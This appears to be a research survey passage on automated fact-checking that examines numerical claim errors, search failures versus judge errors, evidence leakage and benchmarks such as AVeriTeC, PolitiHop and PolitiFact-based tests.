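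Sinha and Shrestha (2026) report in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that their team's main system had a macro-F1 of 58.98 and a ranking score of 24.8% in English. Its F1 was 88.8 on false claims but only 12.7 on "conflicting" ones. A simpler system that compared words, numbers and dates scored 58.78 overall and 18.0 on "conflicting" claims. The main system's F1 scores for the three labels average 57.98, a point below its reported macro-F1, so the simpler system may have given better verdicts.

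The main system may also have learned little about reasoning. Sinha and Shrestha describe its input as the claim joined to each line's verdict. If the input did not include the reasoning itself, the system could only learn which verdicts tend to go with which kinds of claim.

Splitting the claims lowered macro-F1 from 58.98 to 55.79. One likely reason is that each part kept the original claim's label during training, so a true statement taken from a false claim was labelled false. Chungkham and colleagues also found that splitting lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.8 when they used a ranker. Some of their sub-questions directed the model to minor details.

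### Checking trends against data

QuanTemp's evidence is text from web pages, but fact-checkers often consult the data directly. TSVer pairs 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations with 400 time series, which record how measures such as emissions or tax revenue change over time. The series come from Our World in Data, a non-profit publisher of statistics, and average about 11,000 records each. Strong and Vlachos left out claims that need only a simple lookup or sum.

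The system uses a language model to choose data series from their titles and descriptions, then the relevant countries and years. The model then gives one of four verdicts based on those figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 63.6% of the 280 test claims and GPT-5.2 on 62.9%, a difference of two claims. Always answering "refuted" would be right on about 54%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

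Choosing the data was hard. Strong and Vlachos compared the series and years the system chose with those annotators had marked, and Gemini scored only 28 out of 100 for overlap. The score is low partly because the annotators could read the published fact-check while choosing and the model could not. Some of the model's choices that differed from the annotators' may also have been reasonable.

A small mistake in the dates can also matter a great deal. In 2021, Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth. Gemini used the period from 1990, a common baseline for climate claims, to 2019 and found support for it. The annotators also included 2020, when the pandemic sharply changed the figures. The published fact-check had criticised Johnson for using figures that omitted that year. Gemini's 30 years cover 97% of the annotators' 31,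 so the mistake would barely lower the overlap score.

### Four kinds of numerical error

The Eastport claim can go wrong in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The system finds all thefts instead of burglaries |
| Right figure, wrong year or place | It finds burglaries for the surrounding county, or for 2024 |
| Wrong arithmetic | It divides the increase of 480 by 980 instead of 500 and reports a 49% rise |
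| Wrong tolerance | It rejects "doubled" for a 96% rise when the speaker was plainly rounding |

The benchmarks do not sort their errors this way, so it is hard to say how common each kind is. The best evidence on wrong figures comes from Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*. They used software to write 78,503 claims in four languages from 434 tables published by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The tables average nearly 600,000 rows. When their system searched for evidence, it chose the right table for 32% of the sub-claims and extracted the right data for only 18%.

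Similar titles make it harder to find the right dataset. Our World in Data has separate series for a country's yearly carbon dioxide emissions, its emissions per person and its total emissions over time. A claim that a country "emits more" than another could be true on one and false on the others. A system that picks the wrong series may do everything else correctly and return a convincing explanation based on it.

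The year and place a figure refers to are easy to overlook because the figure itself can be genuine. Strong and Vlachos had to add a country to some claims, since a speaker in Britain may say "emissions have fallen" without naming Britain. A system that receives only that sentence would have to guess the country.

Mistakes in calculation include failing to convert units. Chungkham and colleagues give the example of a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure, while another gave $3,718 million, roughly the same amount. The model treated the figures as contradictory and answered "conflicting". The ranker selected a line of reasoning with the right verdict, "true", but that reasoning mentioned only "minor variations" in units and did not convert the dollars. The dollar figure exceeds 400 billion shillings only if the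 exchange rate is above 107.6 shillings to the dollar.

*Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) tested two systems that answer questions about time series, and assessed their figures separately from their reasoning. The data supported only about half of each system's numerical statements, and fewer than half of each system's explanations contained a valid inference. In some cases, the figures were correct and the explanation agreed with the final answer, but the conclusion did not follow from the figures, a mistake that checking each number separately would miss.

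Devasier and colleagues allowed rounding in their claims to make them sound natural, then asked two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3, to check that each claim matched its data. Llama often rejected claims that contained any rounding until the researchers changed its instructions to allow small differences. Rounding also caused most of the cases in which Qwen3 called a claim false.

Devasier and colleagues kept only claims that both models accepted, which removed many harmlessly rounded claims from the benchmark. They then created false numerical claims by multiplying values by factors such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2, which changes them far more than normal rounding would. The benchmark therefore contains few borderline cases and is a weak test of whether a system can tell a rounded figure from a wrong one.

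A fact-checking system should infer the precision a claim requires from its wording, rather than apply a fixed margin such as 5%. "About 5 million" reasonably covers 4.8 million, but "over 5 million" does not, and a small difference can decide whether a country ranks third or fourth. The system should also round only after calculating. A rise from 1.4% to 2.6% is less than a doubling, but rounding the figures to 1% and 3% first would make it a tripling.

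### What code and database queries repair

Language models can write a short program to do a calculation instead of producing the answer as text. If the inputs and formula are right, the program will do the arithmetic correctly every time. A person can also read the program and see which figures it used.

Full time series are often too long for a model to read at once. Before Strong and Vlachos narrowed the data by year and country, the series Gemini selected fitted within a million tokens (word pieces) for only 31% of claims. Database queries can help by searching the whole table and returning only the relevant rows. They can also sort countries or find the highest value in 20 years without the model reading every row.

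Devasier and colleagues tested this approach with Qwen3-30B, an open model that wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. On 317 claims that people had reviewed, it gave the right verdict for 15.5% when it had to find the table and 36.0% when it received the correct one. Finding the table was therefore a large part of the problem, but most verdicts were wrong even when the model had the correct table. It also had to choose the right columns, units and categories, and a query with the wrong country still runs without an error.

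On the full test set, 53% of the system's verdicts on sub-claims were "not enough information". That verdict is safer than calling a claim false after a failed search, but it leaves more than half of the sub-claims for a person to check. Even when the system answered "true", it had extracted the right data only 52% of the time. A query attached to a verdict is therefore useful for finding mistakes, but it does not show that the verdict is correct.

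Code can apply a tolerance consistently once somebody has chosen it. It can also test every plausible starting year with little extra computation. For Eastport, it could show all four results, and a reader would see that "doubled" fits only one of them. This would be more useful than a single verdict that depends on an undisclosed starting year.

Choosing a fair comparison still takes knowledge from outside the table. Fact-checkers often compare emissions with 2005 or 2016 levels because of the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements, but a column of emissions figures doesn't show why those years matter. The meaning of a change can also depend on its cause. V, Setty and colleagues describe a social media claim that the CDC, the US public health agency, had "quietly" deleted 6,000 Covid vaccine deaths from its website. The claim exaggerated a clerical correction. A query could confirm that the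 total had changed by 6,000, but the checker would need the agency's explanation to know that nobody had hidden any deaths.

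## Following the evidence to the verdict: does search fail, or judgement?

A fact-checking system can return a wrong verdict because its search never found the right passage, or because its judge misread a passage that the search did find. Accuracy scores do not distinguish these errors, but the first requires better search and the second a better judge.

Pavlíček and colleagues separated these errors by tracking the reference evidence for each claim from the searched collection to the final verdict. Of the 293 claims they used, 100 came from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a later set of deliberately difficult claims in the same style), and 100 from AVeriTeC (real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated).

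### The parts of the system

The researchers explain their system with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages, which establish that Mira founded Acme, she was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search could easily miss it.

The search step combines BM25 with learned similarity and returns up to 40 passages. A reranker then selects at most eight for the judge, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The judge gives a verdict, marks which passages support or refute the claim, and writes a justification. Validation rules then check whether the parts of this reply agree, and replace the verdict with "not enough information" if they do not.

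A separate component, search control, decides whether to search again. The simplest version searches once, using the claim as the query. The researchers compared it with four others:

- A sufficiency check asks the model whether the passages are enough and, if not, which fact is missing. With the first two Acme passages, it could ask which country Alder is in.
- A question list has the model write up to three questions before searching, with follow-ups for any that remain open.
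- A question chain puts each answer into the next question, much as ProgramFC does. It has to find Mira's name in a source before asking where she was born.
- A search agent chooses its own searches, up to six per claim.

Each version ran on small stores of reference evidence. The two FEVER sets had about 50 passages each, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. The full stores, by comparison, held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, about 73,000 archived web documents. Searching the small stores was almost trivial, so most remaining errors had to come from later steps.

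### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

With the small stores, one search gave the judge all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. The judge had all the evidence in 56 of those cases, the selection step had dropped part of it in two, and the system produced no usable reply in four.

The most common mistake, made on 34 claims, was to answer "not enough information" when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". The judge had complete evidence for 33 of these claims. In 15 of the 33, the judge itself declined to decide. For example, it did not treat a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In four other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the judge required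 evidence about the event itself. Some of these errors are therefore disagreements about how much proof a verdict needs.

The validation rules caused the other 18.

### How a correct verdict becomes "not enough information"

One claim in FEVER is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the sentence as refuting it, but entered "supported" in the final verdict field.

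One rule requires every "supported" verdict to have at least one passage marked as supporting. The judge had marked none for this claim, so the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule had detected a real contradiction, but it could only withdraw the verdict, not correct it. The same thing happened with four other claims. Taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases.

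Another rule applies an extra check to claims about what somebody said. Words such as "declared" trigger the check, but so did a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because the rule treated "states" as a verb. The rule withdrew ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

The rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after. The harm was mainly on AVeriTeC, where the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would have scored. Anyone who saw only the final verdicts would have blamed an overcautious judge instead of the rules.

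A better trigger for the second rule would probably avoid much of this loss, so the figures are weak evidence about validation in general. Such rules also help fact-checkers, who can inspect a verdict more easily when it is tied to a passage.

### Searching the full collections

The table gives accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order, with the range of model calls per claim across the three.

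| How the system searched | Small stores: accuracy (%) | Calls | Full stores: accuracy (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81 / 74 / 65 | 1.0–1.1 | 62 / 57 / 36 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Sufficiency check | 81 / 69 / 65 | 2.1–2.5 | 65 / 56 / 34 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question list | 81 / 70 / 64 | 4.4–4.6 | 63 / 57 / 37 | 4.6 |
| Question chain | 67 / 52 / 45 | 7.9–9.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Search agent | 80 / 67 / 65 | 4.3–7.2 | 66 / 52 / 42 | 7.7–10.9 |

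In the small stores, extra searches had almost nothing left to find. The question chain did much worse than the rest, partly because one invalid intermediate reply made the whole check count as failed, even if the judge still gave a verdict.

Results fell by 17 to 29 points with the full stores, but search failures explain little of the loss on Wikipedia. The judge still received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any, compared with 127 before, and it was right on 101 of them in both conditions. Almost all of the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65.

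For 39 of those 65 claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, which made the right answer obvious. The full collection had pages on the subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict based on them. Judges that Qiu and colleagues trained on unrelated passages made the same kind of mistake. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the additional verdicts were justified, so some may reflect evidence the annotators missed.

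Search was a much bigger problem on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 claims whose annotators cited web pages, 60 had at least one cited page missing from the collection. The collection had every cited page for the other 39, but the judge received all of them for only six claims. The evidence was also harder to read, because the full stores contained raw page text, whereas the small stores contained the annotators' own answers.

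More elaborate searching recovered little of the lost accuracy. The sufficiency check and the question list each completed the evidence for at most three more claims in any of the three sets. The researchers also ran the search agent on 714 Wikipedia claims that they had not used before. It scored 54.2% with nearly nine model calls per claim, while a single search scored 55.7%. The agent gave the judge complete evidence for 233 of the 488 claims that had any, compared with 309 for the single search.

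### Different verdicts on the same request

Small differences in the table mean little, because the judge did not always give the same verdict on the same input. When the researchers reran the single-search system on the small stores, the judge received identical requests for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20. With the full stores, it changed 32 verdicts. The settings should have made its replies repeatable, and the cause is uncertain. Most of the changes cancelled out, but accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57% to 52%.

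A later run kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, which removed most of this variation. The sufficiency check then beat a single search by one to four points, while the question list and the agent still showed no clear gain.

The study has other limits. With about 100 claims in each set, it could miss a gain of several points. The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and they did all the searching with one small model. Few of the claims need long chains of evidence, since most FEVER claims can be checked against a single page. The results are therefore weak evidence about multi-hop claims like the one about Eddie George.

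### Whether larger judges do better

To find out whether the judging errors were specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten judges with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each judge answered "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model did this least. Eight of the ten judges produced the Labor Day contradiction between passage marks and verdict. The researchers did not confirm that the passages contained complete evidence, so some of the "not enough information" verdicts may have been reasonable.

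A companion study by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, supplied the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it gave any other verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

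One claim was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The supplied passage described the attack and the prison sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the passage as support, as the annotators had, but the larger one rejected it because nothing in it connected the named men to the attack. The larger judge's answer may be better for a platform about to label a post about real people, although the benchmark marks it wrong.

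Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the smaller judge, each with the passages in a different order, raised its total from 186 to 196. A more complex procedure, in which some model calls proposed quotations and another checked them, reached 195 at a similar cost when its verdicts could overrule the judge's.

This is not a fair test of what larger models can do, because the researchers developed the instructions with the smaller model and switched off extended reasoning for all models.

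### Recognising that the evidence is not enough

The companion study also removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the official labels, so the models may have memorised the answers or used relevant information in the other passages.

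Some verdicts had no real basis. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The quotation procedure labelled it refuted, citing a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so the automatic check for invented quotations passed it.

Researchers studying this problem have to define sufficient evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts evidence as sufficient if the search returned a summary of the matching fact-check. This definition is of little use for a new rumour that no one has fact-checked yet. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, instead count evidence as sufficient if the passages contain enough information to give a definite answer, which can be judged without knowing the right answer in advance. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly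 to 93% of 115 test cases.

Joren and colleagues also found that search results made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without search results and 52% with them. Part of that drop was desirable because the results often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the results were insufficient.

A system that declined whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence, often because they remembered the missing fact or guessed well. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the sufficiency rating with the model's stated confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, 2026) reports a similar result for scientific claims.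 Accuracy differed little among six models, but declining to answer when confidence was low reduced errors substantially.

Partly relevant evidence is especially likely to mislead a model. *CLADE* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions where the supplied page gave only the broad category of the answer. The models declined to answer 14.7 points more often with these pages than with no page at all, while pages with no information about the answer produced an increase of 28.5 points. One of the three models showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page.

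An unfinished multi-hop check leaves the judge with partial evidence of this kind. Passages showing that Mira founded Acme and that she was born in Alder are both relevant, but the judge cannot reach a verdict without evidence of where Alder is. Telling the judge to decline when unsure may not be enough. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) discusses experiments in which this instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

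### A stronger model with poor evidence

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) concluded that search is the main obstacle. Across four collections, replacing retrieved passages with reference evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 points. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 claims from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific papers.

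| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC accuracy | ClimateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search if the model asked for one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap on AVeriTeC between retrieved and reference evidence to search alone, because the model was the same in both cases. But the model was right on 51 of the 63 claims without evidence and on only 24 with the search results. It may have been marked wrong for answering "not enough information" when the search results did not settle the claim. The search used simple word matching, so a better one would probably have lowered accuracy less.

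The model's 81% score without evidence is also a poor guide to how it would do on new rumours, because it may have seen the AVeriTeC claims and their fact-checks in training. Giving it the reference evidence produced only four more correct verdicts.

These results are compatible with those of Pavlíček and colleagues. In their full stores, the single-search system made 90 errors on claims with reference evidence, and in 65 of them some of that evidence was missing from the collection or the search results. Search is therefore the larger obstacle for real claims checked against web pages, while judgement causes most of the errors once the evidence has been found.

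Wrong labels probably account for some of the errors in both studies. When Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors, both models marked 38% of them as cases where the official label was wrong or debatable.

### When extra searches help

Further searches help most when the first one turns up something else to search for. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, limited how often six models could search. On HotpotQA's two-article questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% with one search, 86% with two and 87% with three. On TriviaQA, where one document is often enough, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 86% with either one search or no limit. Across the models and tests, most of the benefit came from the first three searches.

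Improving each search also helped. On HotpotQA, adding learned similarity and a reranker to BM25 raised accuracy by about nine points on average.

Claim verification can benefit in the same way. *DARE* (2026) checks claims against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Raising the limit from three rounds to five increased its accuracy from 80.6% to 88.1%. One claim it checked was that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where French is spoken. The system needed a second round to check the part about French.

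Extra searches take time and money, and they can also make a model less likely to decline to answer a question that has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%.

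When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, while its ability to decline unanswerable questions kept getting worse. One reason may be that documents seldom contain any sign that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions did. Telling the models that they could decline raised correct refusals by ten points, on average, and lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

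A system could limit the harm by searching again only when it can identify the missing fact, such as the country Alder is in. The sufficiency check that Pavlíček and colleagues tested works roughly this way. It used fewer than three model calls per claim. In their more stable run, it was the only method that consistently improved on a single search, though the gain was small.

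## Tests on claims that really circulated

Someone who writes a claim for a benchmark starts from a page that settles it, but such a page may not exist for a rumour that spreads online. Claims from politics and social media also tend to leave out context, and they often fall somewhere between true and false.

Fact-checkers investigated a claim that people in Holland were protesting against Covid-19 measures. The protest was real, but it was about gas extraction. A checker can discover this only by working out which protest the post referred to. Benchmark builders usually rewrite such claims to make sense on their own, and add the speaker and date. This makes the tests fairer, but it removes a difficult step that systems would face on a live platform.

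PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire", and other organisations use different scales. To make verdicts from many fact-checking organisations comparable, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) maps them onto five labels, turning "half true" into "partly false/misleading". A model can therefore lose marks for a small difference in wording between two scales.

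### PolitiHop: several steps through one article

*Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduced PolitiHop, a set of 500 claims that PolitiFact had investigated. Annotators read PolitiFact's article on each claim and marked sets of sentences that were enough to justify the verdict. One claim was that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after learning that the coronavirus did not affect Muslims. PolitiFact gave two separate reasons to reject it. The video offered as proof was online months before the outbreak, and Muslims can catch the virus.

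About 75% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence, compared with 17% in FEVER. However, the sentences for each claim all come from a single article, so checking it doesn't require hops between documents, as it does in HoVer. The system also doesn't have to search for sources, because a journalist has already found and combined them.

The best model was right on 80.5% of PolitiHop's test claims, but always answering "false" would have been right on 75%. The model gave both the right verdict and a complete set of evidence for only 24.5%. It was designed to pass information between sentences, yet BERT, which read each sentence separately, did almost as well. Training first on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, gave no clear benefit, which suggests that such training is of limited use for political claims. These models are now very old. A more lasting problem is that PolitiHop's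 evidence did not exist until PolitiFact had checked the claim.

### When no page contradicts the claim

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that most automated systems cannot refute new misinformation the way professionals do. Their main example is a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make Covid-19 vaccines. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but nobody has a reason to publish a page denying it if it is false. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it falsely assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

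To see how common this is, the researchers read fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site. They set aside 25 claims that depended on images, scam pages or similar material, and sorted the other 75 by the main method the fact-checkers had used to refute them.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
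| Found facts that made the claim impossible | 20 |
| Traced the claim to satire or another unreliable source | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

Only the 20 claims in the second row suit a system that looks for passages contradicting the claim. An interview transcript can refute the claim that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was never asked about the coronavirus. The claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 is much harder to refute, because it came from a misreading of a tax proposal whose text contains no denial of spying. The checker can use that text as evidence only after establishing that the claim was based on it, which cannot be done by comparing their wording.

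The sample is small and covers two English-language sites, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The argument is about systems that only compare a claim with passages. A newer system could search for a claim's origin and test its assumptions, and a language model might well guess that the shark rumour involves an ingredient. But the judge must also accept this kind of evidence, and the one Pavlíček and colleagues tested did not always do so.

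### How published fact-checks leak into tests

Once fact-checkers publish their findings on a false claim, there is a page that contradicts it. A test that lets systems find that page suffers from evidence leakage, and its scores are weak evidence of how the systems would handle a new rumour. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 collections of claims. Ten contained real misinformation, but none of those had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. PolitiHop's evidence is sufficient but leaked.

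MultiFC is a large collection that pairs real claims with Google search results. Software that looked for fact-checking sites and telltale phrases found leaked evidence, which comes from a fact-check or repeats its findings, for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. Excluding fact-checking sites would not have removed all of it, because other sites repeat their findings. For a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, the results included a Pinterest page that called the reports fake.

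The researchers then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact ratings from the search results without showing it the claims. It was right on 59% of claims with leaked evidence and 23% of those where the software had found none. The two groups had different mixes of ratings, but a further test on the same claims also found higher accuracy with the leaked evidence than without it.

Finding an old fact-check is useful in a working product. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls reusing fact-checks a highly effective way to debunk claims, but notes that researchers regard it as "cheating". Both views are reasonable, because recognising an old claim is a different task from checking a new one.

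### AVeriTeC: evidence as questions and answers

In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to avoid both leaked and insufficient evidence. Their collection has 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them from web pages, which were supposed to date from before the claim.

One claim, from November 2020, is that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. According to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which applies when the evidence points both ways or the speaker has chosen only the convenient part. The other labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

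For each claim, a second annotator saw only the questions and answers and chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, the claim went through another round. For the 2025 test set, the organisers discarded claims on which the annotators still disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the most disputed claims.

Researchers have run three competitions in this series. A verdict counts as correct only if the system also returns good enough evidence.

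| Competition | Test claims | Best score | Evidence required | Models allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, text | 1,215 | 63% | Enough wording in common with the reference evidence | Any |
| 2025, text | 1,000 | 33.2% | More than half of the facts in the reference evidence | Open models on one graphics processor, within a minute per claim |
| 2026, text and images | 352 | 54.6% | At least 30% of the reference evidence | Any |

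The 63% and 33.2% scores were measured differently, so the drop does not mean that systems got worse. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, measured the first result with a word-matching method that turned out to have almost no relation to human ratings of the evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced it with a language model that compares individual facts, and also limited the computing power systems could use.

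The new measure can still penalise good evidence. Human reviewers found nearly 80% of the sampled evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but judged that about 41% covered little or none of the reference evidence. A system can therefore lose credit for a correct verdict if it uses different evidence from the annotators.

In another respect, the competition is easier than real fact-checking. The organisers supplied about 1,000 web addresses per claim, collected partly by searching with the annotators' questions and answers. In a test on 20 claims, searches using the claim alone found complete evidence for six, searches using machine-written questions for nine, and searches using the annotators' questions for 16. The organisers' full set of searches found it for 19. The supplied addresses therefore removed most of the difficulty of knowing what to ask.

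### Insufficient and conflicting evidence

The 2025 systems failed almost completely on the two labels that express doubt. The table also includes the winner of the 2026 competition, which Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

| Correct label | 2025: winner | 2025: average of seven teams | 2026: winner |
|---|---|---|---|
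| Supported | 18% | 22% | 65% |
| Refuted | 40% | 28% | 57% |
| Not enough evidence | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6% | 2% | 29% |

The percentages for the last two labels are based on very few claims. In 2025, about 42 test claims were labeled "not enough evidence" and 17 "conflicting evidence", so the winner's 6% on the latter is a single claim. The 2026 winner got about two of seven conflicting-evidence claims right. Still, other teams also scored low on these labels. In 2026, a system using Gemini 3 Pro scored 5% on "not enough evidence" and 0% on "conflicting evidence", and one using GPT-5.1 scored 14% and 0%.

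Because the labels are rare, a team loses little by ignoring them, and some teams in 2025 never used them. The labels may be much more common on a live platform, since evidence is often scarcest when a claim first appears.

Human reviewers also chose their own verdicts based on the evidence that the 2025 systems had retrieved. When a reviewer judged that evidence insufficient, the system had agreed 24% of the time and had called the claim supported or refuted 70% of the time. This comparison does not depend on the reference evidence, so it is a better sign of overconfidence than the competition scores, although it covers fewer than 40 samples.

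Stronger models probably helped with the other labels in 2026, but better web scraping mattered too. The winning team, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, re-downloaded pages that the organisers' software had failed to read and gained 24% more text about the claims. Cao and colleagues found that most systems did better on the 22 claims published after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended. One would expect the opposite if the model were mostly reproducing old fact-checks from its training data, but 22 claims are too few to rule that out.

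### Knowing how the story ended

The right verdict on a claim can depend on the date. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory. It reversed the policy because the idea had begun to receive serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this example to distinguish two ways a model can benefit from hindsight: it may read pages published after the claim, or it may have learned the later outcome during training.

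Lu and Setiawan tried to date the web pages behind AVeriTeC's answers. Among 2,232 answers whose pages carried a usable date, 419 (19%) came from pages published after the claim, despite the collection's rule against this. A model judged 84.4% of the true and false claims correctly with all the evidence, but 78.2% with only the evidence that could be dated to before the claim. Many pages had no clear date, so this restriction also removed some legitimate evidence. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of the drop to hindsight. They found almost no effect on QuanTemp++, the numerical collection that V and colleagues built with date filters.

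How much a model relies on memory of the claims is harder to measure. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B recognised 42% of the true AVeriTeC claims, but only 13% when the names of people, places and organisations were hidden. Overall accuracy fell by just three points, because the model called more claims false and most of them were. The names might have helped the model recall the outcome, but some claims are also impossible to judge without them, such as a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. Better evidence for memory is that a model trained on data from before the claims did not show the same fall.

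Scores without evidence vary widely between models. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o without evidence was right on 53.2% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, less than the 61% it would have got by always answering "refuted". The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 did far better without evidence in the small test by Usmanova and colleagues.

### Fifteen models and six PolitiFact ratings

The largest recent test on political claims is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by DeVerna and colleagues (November 2025). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model received each claim with the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

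| Help given to the model | Effect on macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Extended reasoning | Up 0.06 on average, but down for one model |
| Web search, OpenAI models | Up 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini |
| Web search, Google models | Down |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles | Up to 0.90 |

The scores without help are lower than they would be on a true-or-false test, because choosing "False" for a claim rated "Mostly False" counts as entirely wrong. Web search helped only the OpenAI models. Google's models rarely cited pages, which suggests they were not searching effectively.

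The summaries produced by far the largest gains, but they contained the answer. GPT-3.5 condensed each PolitiFact article into a paragraph, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. The search ranked the matching summary in the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could do well by recognising that summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning. Their test supports the narrower conclusion that models can find and apply an existing fact-check. It doesn't show how well they would judge a new claim from the documents that a PolitiFact journalist starts with. Finding existing fact-checks also explains some of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

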